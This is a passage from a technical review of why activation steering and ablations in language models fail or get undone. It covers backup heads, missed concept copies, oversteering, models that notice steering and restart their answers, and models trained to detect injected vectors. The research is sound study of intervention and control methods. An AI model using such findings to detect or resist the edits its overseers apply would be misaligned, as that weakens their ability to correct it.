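The figures for how much the final normalization contributes to self-repair measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of about 30% is a share of what the deleted head contributed to one token's logit. Ahmad and colleagues' ceiling of 4.5% is a share of the change in a later unit's contribution. Gong and colleagues' 80% is the share of the backups' growth in importance that remained with the normalization frozen.

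Swapping a neuron's activation for its value on another statement also differs from deleting a head because it needn't shorten the final vector. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the vector grew as the dose moved away from normal, so the normalization slightly weakened the later units' contributions. Ahmad and colleagues therefore say that their low figure doesn't carry over to deletions. Their stronger argument is that rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't turn a unit that opposes the verdict into one that supports it, and they saw many units make that change.

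In GPT-2 small, freezing the normalization raised CoAx's AUC from 0.941 to 0.983. It reduced the growth of the other heads more than that of the backup heads, which made the backups easier to identify. So the 30% figure is usable as a rough estimate for deletions, but rescaling doesn't explain why particular heads take over from the name movers.

### Why a network would have self-repair at all

Chinchilla 7B compensated for deleted components even though it was trained without dropout, which might produce backups by rewarding a network for working despite damage. Dropout may still strengthen the effect in models that use it. Without dropout, training doesn't delete components, so it would never reinforce a backup that did nothing until a deletion. It could reinforce a component that also does something useful in normal runs.

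Instruction tuning isn't the source either. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights responding in the base versions of all four models, which had no instruction tuning, so the counterweights develop while a model is learning to predict text.

Rushing and Nanda suggest an explanation they call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction, and each layer reduces its remaining error. Suppose an early component writes a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so, and also writes a signal that the copying is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. Deleting that head leaves the first signal in place but removes the second, so a later head copies the name without any component having to detect the damage.

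Some direct evidence suggests that self-repair is part of a model's ordinary computation rather than a reaction to damage. Rushing and Nanda tripled the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium and added it to the head's input. The head then contributed less, as expected if its output also signals that the work is done. In GPT-2 small, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. The backups also copy names in some ordinary text when nothing has been deleted, which could explain why training preserves them.

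The hypothesis predicts counterweights, since later components should do less when earlier ones have done more. It doesn't easily explain some other findings. Some heads respond to their own output by contributing more. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, don't seem to be repaired. Some tasks also depend on several specialized heads working in sequence, and later layers may have no second copy of that sequence. Rushing and Nanda present the idea as speculative and list much of this evidence against it.

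The simplest version, in which later heads respond only to the current prediction, also fits the name movers poorly. McDougall and colleagues had found that most backups hardly react when only the direction that predicts the name is removed from their input. An attention head's query weights help determine where it attends, its key weights determine which positions match, and its value weights determine what it copies. Across the ten later heads in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues found that the slopes were steeper where the name movers' output aligned better with the query weights, with a rank correlation of 0.82, but found no such relation for the key or value weights. This suggests that the name movers mainly change where the backups attend, though ten heads are a small sample.

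Self-repair might also be a by-product of coping with bad input. Real text contains typos and missing words, and a model that can work around them might work around a missing head too. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences, then deleted or replaced some of the numbers at test time. The models often still predicted the right next number. To trace the recovery, the researchers restored the original activations one position at a time. In the first layer of a 10-layer model, restoring a corrupted position changed the answer about 20 times as much as restoring a clean one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring a clean position had the larger effect.

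Models can recover from corrupted sequences without having trained on them, but such training helps. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, the larger model's accuracy didn't fall to half until 90% of the positions were corrupted, up from 40%. Recovery also didn't depend on any one layer's heads, since ablating up to all eight heads in a single layer barely lowered accuracy on average. This is consistent with many components being able to supply the same information. However, Garg and Beck describe recovery from bad input as related to self-repair but distinct from it, and they didn't test whether the same components do both. Their result makes it more plausible that robustness can arise without training for it, but it doesn't explain the backups in GPT-2 small.

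### Edited states that no prompt produces

All of these explanations assume that a model's response to an edit reflects how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it may not. An ablation can create a combination of activations that no input would produce, and training doesn't prepare a model to respond sensibly to such a state. Some apparent repair could be an artifact of the edit. They first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but then found that part of the effect came from the final normalization.

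*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering almost always leads to activations that no prompt could produce. A model with a limited context window can receive only finitely many prompts, so at any layer those prompts produce a finite set of points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points will almost never land exactly on another.

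Steering vectors aren't random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations, and the proof has to account for this. Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered state and the state that some other prompt produces as a function of the model's weights. If the network's nonlinear functions are smooth enough, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. The proof therefore needs only one choice of weights for which the two states differ, and they construct one for vectors made by subtracting average activations. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's state exactly at one token, the states of the two runs almost surely differ at the next.

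The theorem has limited force as an objection because it concerns only exact matches. A steering vector a millionth the length of a typical activation would also almost surely produce a state that no prompt reaches, yet the model would behave nearly as before. The relevant question for self-repair is how far an edited state lies from natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Their proof also covers added vectors but not ablation, and it assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers.

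Self-repair occurs even when the edits are mild, so it doesn't come only from extreme states. Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the core neurons in the true-or-false experiments stayed within the range between their values on two ordinary statements, and the later units still responded. The full set of activations may still have been one that no prompt produces, so this doesn't completely rule out that self-repair is a reaction to damage. The backup heads in GPT-2 small respond to the loss of a particular signal rather than to disturbance in general. In the control experiment, removing other sets of three heads disturbed the output about as much as removing the name movers did, but it didn't trigger the backups.

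## Missed copies, excessive strength and other reasons a behavior returns

A behavior may return after an activation edit because the network compensates, because the edit missed a copy of the information, or because the edit was strong enough to distort the output. Developers need to know the cause so they can widen an edit that missed a copy or weaken one that distorted the output.

### Concepts stored in more than one direction

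Researchers first studied missed copies using harmless attributes, such as a word's part of speech, in work on concept erasure. The aim of concept erasure is to change activation vectors so that no linear probe can detect the attribute in them. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of a vector's entries and compares it with a threshold.

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in 2020. It trains a probe, projects out the direction the probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until the probes do no better than guessing. One round is rarely enough, because a good probe gives more weight to less noisy entries, so its direction differs from the difference between the two groups' averages. Suppose the averages differ by (2, 2) and the second entry is twice as noisy as the first. The best probe then weights the entries 4 to 1. Projecting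 out its direction leaves a difference of about (−0.35, 1.41), which is about half as long as the original, and a second probe will find it. With real activations, the procedure can take dozens of rounds.

That doesn't mean the model holds dozens of copies. Belrose and colleagues proved in 2023 that linear probes fail completely if and only if every group has the same average activation. Their method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), therefore removes the whole difference between averages in one step. For an attribute with two values, it edits only one direction. In the example, it would remove all of (2, 2) at once.

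Even a perfect linear erasure can leave information behind. If an entry is always 0 for one group and equally often 1 or −1 for the other, the averages match and a linear probe learns nothing, but an MLP layer can still tell the groups apart. Attention heads in the next layer can also bring an erased attribute back from other positions. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit each layer's edit to the activations produced after scrubbing the earlier layers.

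An edit can also remove a direction that the behavior never depended on. Amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021) checks for this by measuring whether erasing an attribute harms word prediction more than erasing the same number of random directions. In a more recent case, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) trained two probes on the same layer of a Qwen model. One predicted how willing the model was to take risks and the other how eager it was to use tools, with almost equal accuracy (R² of 0.795 and 0.792). Steering along the tool-use direction increased tool use, but steering along the risk direction only made the model do less.

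None of these cases is compensation, because the information that the edit missed was there all along.

### Later layers that rebuild what an edit removed

Rebuilding is harder to classify. The most direct measurements come from Ouro-2.6B, a transformer that runs its 48 layers four times before producing a token. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) estimated, for each word, a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. They then took questions the model answered correctly and projected out the direction for each question's concept.

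When Wang and Reid made this deletion in loops 2 to 4, 71% of the answers stayed correct. All 42 stayed correct when they made it in loop 2 alone, so the later loops had made the deletion harmless. But the later loops could restore only so much. When Wang and Reid also removed the ten word directions that together best reconstructed the model's state in loop 2, only 6 of the 42 answers stayed correct. Removing ten directions for random words left at least 87% of answers correct.

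Another experiment replaced a concept instead of deleting it and measured how often the answer changed to match. The replacement worked in 38% of trials when maintained through loops 2 to 4, but in only 21% when made in loop 2 alone. In trials where the loop-2 replacement failed, the new answer had typically risen to 7th place among all tokens by the end of that loop. By the end of loop 4, it had dropped to 44th and the original answer was back in first place.

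This probably isn't compensation in the strict sense. According to Wang and Reid, each loop works out the relevant concepts again from the prompt, whether or not the previous loop was edited, which would make this redundancy. Freezing loop 3 at its original outputs would settle the question, but the experiments didn't include that test. Ouro's training also rewards a readable answer at the end of every loop, which may encourage this recomputation.

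Edits made only in loop 4 also usually failed, with a 25% success rate, even though no later loop could undo them. The original answer already ranked first when loop 4 began, and the edit wasn't enough to displace it.

Editing a single layer can also have little effect in ordinary transformers. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They also made scrambled versions that paired the words with the wrong answers. During a run on a scrambled prompt, they replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the correct prompt. Doing this at one layer and every layer after it made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Doing it at only the first of those layers produced less than 2% of that gain. Later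 heads could still read the scrambled examples at earlier positions, so the single-layer edit probably missed most of the relevant information.

The timing of an edit can cause the same problem. Yap steered a model toward acting on its own instead of asking the user for help. The steering worked when it covered the prompt, but had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only while the model generated its response. Yap concludes that the choice between asking and acting is made while the model reads the prompt.

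### Whether the residual stream drifts back

If later layers keep pulling the residual stream back, a developer could steer at several layers. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) do this in *CircuitSteer*. They pick SAE latents that are active together and point in similar directions at successive layers, then add a steering vector at each of those layers. One reason they give is that this prevents the stream from "recovering toward the unsteered trajectory" between edits.

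Their experiments measure the unwanted behavior and the text's perplexity (how poorly a language model predicts it), but not that recovery. On Gemma-2-2B, steering four layers instead of one raised the reduction in toxicity from 0.040 to 0.086 on a scale from 0 to 1. We would expect this if the stream drifts back, but we would also expect it without drift, because four vectors push more in total than one. A fair comparison would apply the same total push at a single layer.

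The other results give the drift explanation little support. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single-layer version of CircuitSteer reduced toxicity as much as the full method (0.090) and reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, by more (0.193 against 0.128). On Gemma, the full method did better on both. Steering only one layer also pushed Gemma's text outside the accepted quality range in the sycophancy test. So steering several layers can help, but it is unclear why.

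In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected concept vectors into Llama-3.1-8B and compared the residual stream at each later layer with the stream from an uninjected run. Over those layers, the angle between the two streams shrank, and so did the component of their difference along the injected vector. The researchers conclude that the network actively weakens the injection.

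The shrinking angle between the edited and unedited streams is weak evidence that later layers compensate for the edit. Suppose the original stream has length 10 and the edit adds a vector of length 5 at a right angle to it. The cosine similarity between the two streams is then 0.89. If later layers add the same outputs in both runs, and the original stream grows to length 50 while staying at a right angle to the added vector, the similarity rises to 0.995 even though no layer has counteracted the edit.

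The second measurement is better because the added component can shrink only if later layers partly cancel it. It is the best direct evidence here for a response inside the residual stream. But Hahami and colleagues don't report what happens to a random vector of the same length, so the network may simply dampen any disturbance. The decay also doesn't explain well why their late injections had little effect, since a vector added at layer 20 has fewer layers in which to fade.

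### Why more strength can undo an edit's effect

Steering vectors often need to be large to work. The vectors that worked for Shih and colleagues were 77 times as long as the natural difference between the two runs in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At their natural length, the vectors had almost no effect, so developers have good reason to increase the strength.

The reason for the rise and fall that Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved is easiest to see when the steering happens just before the output and the final normalization stays fixed. Each token's logit then changes along a straight line,

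logitᵢ(α) = aᵢ + sᵢα

where aᵢ is the starting logit and the slope sᵢ measures how strongly the steering vector favors that token. Applying the softmax and differentiating gives

d(log pᵢ)/dα = sᵢ − s̄(α)

where s̄ is the average slope of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability as long as its slope is above this average. But as α grows, probability moves to the steepest tokens and the average rises. It overtakes one token after another, and each starts to lose probability once that happens. Only the steepest tokens keep gaining.

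Take three tokens with starting logits 0, −3 and 2 and slopes 1, 2 and 0:

| Strength α | Token 1 (slope 1) | Token 2 (slope 2) | Token 3 (slope 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Suppose token 3 begins a lie, token 1 begins an honest answer, and token 2 is an extreme word that the vector favors. As α increases, the probability of the honest answer rises from 0.12 to 0.45 and then falls to 0.05, below where it started, although nothing in this system responds to the edit. The peak is at exactly α = 2.5, where the average slope reaches 1.

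The arithmetic also shows that an unwanted behavior can come back when a test scores a group of tokens, as a test of deception nearly always would. A single token's probability can't fall and then recover, because the average slope only rises. But if a test counts both token 2 and token 3 as dishonest, the measured dishonesty falls from 0.88 to 0.55 and then rises to 0.95.

When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real models at very high strength, the vector for "lying" gave high probability to words such as "thieves" and "truth", which relate to lying but aren't lies. They also used another model to score whether sampled answers showed the target concept. As strength increased, the score usually rose and then leveled off, but in some cases it dropped again because punctuation had become the most likely next token.

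The best strength also depends on the prompt, because the starting logits determine where each peak falls. The same strength can be too weak for one prompt and past the peak for another.

### Dose curves in a larger model

Yap measured how behavior changes with strength in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its weights for each token, here about 3 billion of 35 billion. It worked through 50 tasks as an agent that could run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user a question. Yap steered it with five vectors, each meant to change one trait. Two of them show how differently the curves can behave:

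| Vector and strength | Questions to the user per task | Other tool calls per task | Tasks with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Autonomy, 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| Autonomy, 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
| Autonomy, 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| Autonomy, 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Tool use, 1 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 52% |
| Tool use, 2 | 0.34 | 1.48 | 58% |
| Tool use, 3 | 0.26 | 4.00 | 26% |

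(A question to the user counts as a tool call.)

As the strength of the autonomy vector increases, independent action rises, levels off and then collapses, because at strength 5 the model stops calling tools. Yap found a similar curve for a vector meant to control deference to the user.

Yap describes the tool-use curve as a phase transition, in which performance gets worse at medium strength before the model settles into near-constant web searching. Only the share of tasks without a tool call gets worse, rising from 38% to 58% (19 to 29 tasks). The average number of tool calls other than questions rises at every step, so at medium strength the remaining tasks involve more of them. The curve therefore doesn't clearly show resistance that eventually gives way.

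The vectors for persistence and risk-taking produced a third pattern, in which the model asked fewer questions but did little else instead. At the best setting for the risk vector, 70% of tasks ended without a tool call. A test that only counted questions would have scored this as a success. The same could easily happen in a test for deception, since a model that produces nothing useful also tells few lies.

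### Steering that works backwards

Some edits push a behavior in the wrong direction from the start. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering that works on average can still have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. Across 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behavior and personality, steering was more reliable when the individual activation differences used to build a vector pointed in similar directions.

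Suppose, for example, that changing the activation by (4, 1) would produce the desired behavior for one input, and changing it by (−2, 1) would do so for another. The steering vector is the average of these changes, (1, 1). Adding it helps the first input but moves the second input's activation slightly away from its target, because the dot product of (1, 1) and (−2, 1) is −1. Increasing the strength moves that activation even further away.

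A change in the mix of test inputs can shift the average result and make an edit seem to have stopped working. Some methods can also increase the behavior they are meant to reduce. When Saadatinia and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, the methods they compared with CircuitSteer either had almost no effect or made it worse.

### The Gemma 3 test

If a model resists steering until its output becomes incoherent, no strength will work. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal blog post, argues that larger models are approaching this point. Its author asked Gemma 3 models of several sizes what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon), and tried to make them answer "owl" by adding the difference between a model's activations for "owl" and for "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. At each strength, the models also received five simple Python problems to test whether they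 could still function.

The smaller models had a range of strengths at which they gave the wrong answer and could still write code. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two other questions, which the author tried only on the three smallest models, the usable range again shrank as model size increased.

The post offers this as an early warning, and the experiment is too small to support much more than that. Five coding problems are a crude measure of competence. The vector for the caracara question also pushed the model from "hawk" toward "owl", when the answer it had to overcome was "falcon". (The vectors for the other two questions did use the correct answer.)

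Readers of the post suggested other explanations. The vectors may have been poor, and editing one layer may not be enough. Larger models may represent facts in more complicated shapes, so adding a vector, which shifts activations in a straight line, produces states that never occur in normal use. One reader thought the resistance came from self-repair. The author guesses that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy, which would make this a case of missed copies. The author also suspects a specific false fact is an unusually hard target.

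Other results support that suspicion. CircuitSteer reduced toxicity in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model while perplexity stayed near normal, and Yap's autonomy vector had a large effect on a 35-billion-parameter model. Size alone evidently doesn't stop steering from working, but it may be harder to make a large model produce false statements that contradict what it learned in training than to change its tone or habits.

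### Measurements that can separate the causes

To tell whether a network is compensating, one has to look at what the later components do. The shape of the dose curve isn't enough, because oversteering and compensation both produce smooth curves.

The most informative experiment would repeat the freezing test at every strength, comparing a free run with one where all later components are frozen. If the final normalization is frozen too, each logit in the frozen run changes linearly with strength, and the arithmetic of the three-token example applies exactly. A rise and fall that appears in both runs comes from the softmax. If the unwanted behavior is stronger in the free run, the later components are helping to restore it.

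Measuring how much of the difference between the edited and unedited streams lies along the added vector at each layer would show where this happens. The test should be repeated with random vectors of the same length, because the results can differ between models. When Shih and colleagues compared vectors of equal length in Llama, the intended one produced 82% of the reference effect and the alternatives at most 9%. In Qwen, the intended vector produced 54%, but three comparison vectors produced 61% to 67%, so a response to steering in Qwen might have little to do with the particular concept.

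Shih and colleagues also added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. Subtracting it early removed its task-specific effect, so the effect depended on the vector remaining in the residual stream. The same procedure could test for compensation. If later layers had already cancelled half of the vector, subtracting all of it would leave the stream shifted by half the vector in the opposite direction.

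*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) uses a different design to test for redundancy in models that have several parallel residual streams. It deletes two streams, restores one, and measures how much of the damage to the model's predictions disappears. The two streams hold the same information if restoring either one repairs nearly all the damage, and different parts of it if neither is enough alone. A developer could run the same test on two directions that both seem to carry a behavior, and would learn whether removing only one of them could ever have worked.

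## Models that correct themselves while being steered

When a steered model processes its own off-topic answer, it may correct the answer while the edit is still active. To measure how often this happens, McKenzie and colleagues steered five models toward topics unrelated to the question and counted the responses in which a model stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and then made a better attempt. They call this behavior endogenous steering resistance (ESR).

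### The experiment

The researchers asked 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. In each trial, they picked a random SAE latent and added its direction to the residual stream at one layer for every generated token. To keep the steering off topic, they excluded the 100 latents that were most active when the model answered the same question without steering. They also excluded latents with abstract labels, because models have trouble recognizing steering toward abstract concepts as abnormal.

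Weak steering had little effect and strong steering produced nonsense, so the researchers set the strength separately for each latent, aiming for an average first-attempt score of 30 out of 100. Without steering, the average was about 91.

Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored each attempt within an answer on how well it addressed the question and avoided the steered topic. It counted a new attempt only where the answer explicitly started over, with words such as "let me try again". An answer counts as ESR if it contains at least two attempts and the last one scores higher than the first.

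In one trial, the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a latent for lists of human body positions. The model's answer first told the reader to stand with feet together, lean forward and count each "zap" in the body. After a similar passage about sitting, the model wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", wrote that these methods weren't real, and explained probability properly. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second still referred to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

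### How often models recovered

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. About half of those restarts led to a better attempt, so its ESR rate was 3.8%. The other four models (Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters) stayed below 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 trials, which is good evidence that the steering caused the restarts.

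Most steered answers showed no explicit recovery. Even in the model that recovered most often, about 93% of answers contained no restart and 96% contained no successful one. These figures somewhat understate how often derailed answers recover, because some answers never went off topic. First attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. If on-topic attempts scored about 90 and derailed ones about 0, the actual average of 26 would mean that roughly 70% of answers were derailed, with an ESR rate of about 5% among those. However, the bar for success is low, since any improvement over the first attempt counts.

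Two checks support the basic finding. Four other judge models scored a sample of the answers and also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first. ESR also occurred when the steering vectors were made from random Wikipedia articles instead of SAE latents, at a rate of 3.6%, though this test had only 278 answers.

The comparison between models is weaker because Llama-3.3-70B is the only large model in the set, so its higher rate could come from its size, architecture or training. The researchers also steered it at layer 33, although its SAE was trained on layer 50, partly because ESR was easier to see there. They acknowledge that choosing the layer this way could bias the results.

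### What triggers a restart

A model could restart because it reads its own off-topic text or because it detects the steering in its activations. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of the steered model's off-topic answers and presented them to the unsteered model as its own writing. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the text. With steering, the rate on the same questions was 2–3%.

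So reading the text is enough to trigger a restart, and the model needs no internal detector of steering. Steering hinders recovery. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. Multiplying how often each model corrected itself by how often the correction helped gives a successful recovery rate of roughly 7–13% without steering and 1–1.5% with it. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers needed long off-topic passages and so left out questions on which the steered model had corrected itself early.

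ESR still counts as compensation, because the edit causes the off-topic text and that text causes the model to restore what the edit disrupted. But the model can compensate this way only when the edit leaves something in the text that looks wrong.

The researchers also looked for internal features involved in restarts. They compared normal answers with answers shuffled among the questions, and found 26 SAE latents whose activity differed between the two. They then set these latents to zero while the steering was on. As a control, they did the same with random latents that were active about as often and as strongly. The table also includes a separate experiment, in which they told the model to watch for going off topic:

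| Condition (Llama-3.3-70B) | Answers with a restart | Answers with a successful restart |
|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 latents set to zero | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, random latents set to zero | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| Steering, self-monitoring prompt | 31.7% | 14.8% |

Zeroing the 26 latents cut restarts by 25% and hardly changed the quality of first attempts, so the latents contribute specifically to restarting. Most restarts remained, so other parts of the network must contribute to restarting too.

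It's also unclear what these latents do. They were 4.4 times as active during off-topic passages as in answers that needed no correction, as they might be if they detected off-topic text. But some of them respond more to on-topic text, and removing only those reduced restarts about as much as removing the others. A check on 20 new questions was too small to help much. When the researchers zeroed all 26 latents, the share of successful restarts fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three answers out of 240.

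### Staying on topic after a restart

Once the model has written a few sentences about probability, those sentences make further sentences about probability more likely. This could keep the answer on topic without any resistance to the steering, which continues to push at every token. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 ESR episodes, using a simpler score for relevance:

- Steered text with no helpful opening scored 8.7.
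- Steered text that followed an on-topic opening, written without steering and as long as the model's own corrected passage, scored 30.4.
- The model's own corrected text, written under steering, scored 54.5.

The on-topic opening raised the score by about 22 points and the natural correction raised it by about 46, so on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest several explanations for the other half. The words of the correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, since they explicitly reject the earlier topic. Correcting may activate other mechanisms, perhaps including the 26 latents. Or the model may use the steering signal as information about what to suppress.

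The comparison may also favor the natural corrections because it leaves out the failed ones. An ESR episode is by definition one in which the last attempt was better than the first, so the 447 episodes exclude every failed restart, while the continuations from the on-topic openings were not filtered this way. About half of all restarts under steering fail, so the filter could make a large difference. A fairer test would include the failed restarts, or would have the steered model continue several times from the opening words of each successful correction. Until someone runs such a test, the extra improvement is only weak evidence that the model resists the steering vector itself.

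### Making models restart more often

The self-monitoring prompt in the table told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. It raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but about half of the restarts still failed. The prompt made the model try more often without making it better at recovering. It may simply have made phrases like "wait, that's not right" more likely. The unsteered control used the plain questions, so we can't tell how often the prompt alone would cause restarts.

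This is a practical concern for anyone who relies on steering, because an ordinary instruction can quadruple the number of successful recoveries. A user could write such an instruction without knowing that the model is being steered.

Training had a similar effect. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic answers that wandered off topic, admitted it and then answered correctly, training the model only on the recovery. As they increased the share of these examples, the model restarted more often, but the proportion of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. The total number of recoveries still rose much higher. On their project page, they report an ESR rate of 18.3% after fine-tuning, up from 0.4%.

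The examples taught the model what a correction looks like, but none of this training took place under steering, so the model never had to write a good answer while a vector steered it away from one. Training under steering might raise the success rate, and the researchers list it as a next step.

### Detecting an edit without resisting it

Models can also learn to detect steering directly from its effect on their activations. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to do this. They added a vector for a concept, such as London, at one layer and one token of the prompt, and trained the model to report whether an injection had occurred and identify the concept. The training also included random vectors and prompts with no injection, so a model couldn't succeed by always answering yes.

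After training on 500 concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of 121 new concepts, up from 7.9% before training. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time, and none of the models reported an injection when there was none. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) later reused this kind of training to check its own measurements and again found very reliable detection on new directions.

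The training taught the model to detect certain vector directions rather than steering in general. Rivera and Africa made their training vectors by subtracting average activations. When other methods were used to make vectors for the same concepts, the detection rate was at least 64% if their cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or higher, and at most 9% if it was below 0.3. A model trained this way could therefore miss an edit made with a different method.

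Next they tested whether detection helps a model resist. They asked 150 factual questions while steering toward a particular wrong answer, and measured how often the model gave that answer, averaged over six strengths:

| Model | Injections detected after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before training | Steered to the wrong answer, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
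| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer, partly because they stayed coherent under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, so they didn't count as the targeted wrong answer. The trained model stayed fluent and often gave the targeted wrong answer.

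The training also damaged the models. Gemma 2 9B, which shows the largest increase in the table, fell from 82.8% to 13.0% on a test of school mathematics. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. A model that has lost some of its knowledge and its tendency to refuse is probably easier to steer for that reason alone. Measuring how much detection itself contributes would require comparing these models with others that had the same amount of fine-tuning on an unrelated task. The results show that a model can detect steering very well and still not resist it, but they don't show that detection makes a model more vulnerable.

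The mechanism behind detection helps explain why it doesn't lead to resistance. In Gemma 2 9B, later layers gradually turn the different injected vectors toward one shared direction that makes the model report an injection. The average cosine similarity with that direction rises from about 0.2 at the injected layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. Rivera and Africa argue that this signal supports the report but doesn't feed back into the computation to cancel the vector. By the time the signal is strongest, hardly any layers remain to use it. The model could still act on it over several tokens, by first writing that something is wrong and then reading what it wrote, but a short factual answer leaves little room for that.

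Some models detect injections without any special training, though much less reliably. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers told Gemma 3 27B that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. At a moderate strength, it detected 10.8% of injections, with no false alarms. When they also removed the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They argue that training a model to refuse also teaches it to deny having thoughts or internal states, which hides some of what it can detect.

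The ability to detect injections seems to come from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The version of Gemma that had only learned to predict text reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability first appeared after preference training, not after the earlier stage of imitating good answers.

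Yes-or-no tests of detection need careful controls, especially in small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injecting a concept into Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. This shift fully explained its apparent detection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) suggests that even accurate detection may reflect sensitivity to anything irregular rather than knowledge of the model's own states. This distinction matters less for compensation than for claims about introspection, since either kind of signal could trigger a response.

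Detecting an edit can affect a model even if the model doesn't resist it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) points out that a steered model may comply because it noticed the steering. If so, its good behavior in a test might disappear with a different edit that it doesn't detect.

### Recovery without an announcement

A model can drift back to the question without saying that it made a mistake, and the ESR rate doesn't count this. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure this silent recovery with a second judge, which rated from 0 to 10 how far an answer had moved from off-topic to on-topic text. A person rated 40 of the same answers without seeing the judge's scores. For answers the judge scored 8 or higher, the person's average was 3.3. The judge had mistaken several other things for recovery, including answers that had never gone off topic and answers in other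 languages. The researchers therefore dropped the measure, and the rate of silent recovery remains unknown.

The evidence is better for silent correction within a single forward pass. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) fed artificial activation vectors with the same overall statistics as real ones into the middle layers of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Real vectors usually grow a little longer at each layer. The artificial ones often shrank at first, but their growth rate approached that of real vectors in later layers. The researchers conclude that the layers pull unnatural activations toward the regions where activations from normal text lie, which they call basins.

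The pull could preserve the edit's effect instead of returning the vector to its original state, if the edited vector moves into a natural region that corresponds to different behavior. Finlayson and colleagues think steering works this way. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found one basin for refusing and another for complying. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

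If later layers pull activations toward stable regions, or basins, that could explain why weak edits fade and stronger ones last. Suppose the boundary between two basins lies 5 units away along the steering vector. Later layers would pull an activation moved 3 units back toward its starting point, but would carry one moved 6 units further into the new basin. Researchers used this idea to choose a steering strength for each activation separately, and the model wrote more text in the target language than it did with one fixed strength. It is unknown whether the same holds for a behavior as varied as deception, which may have no single basin.

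### Reasoning models and larger models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer and often check their work along the way. This should give them more chances to catch the effects of steering, but steering also has more text to affect.

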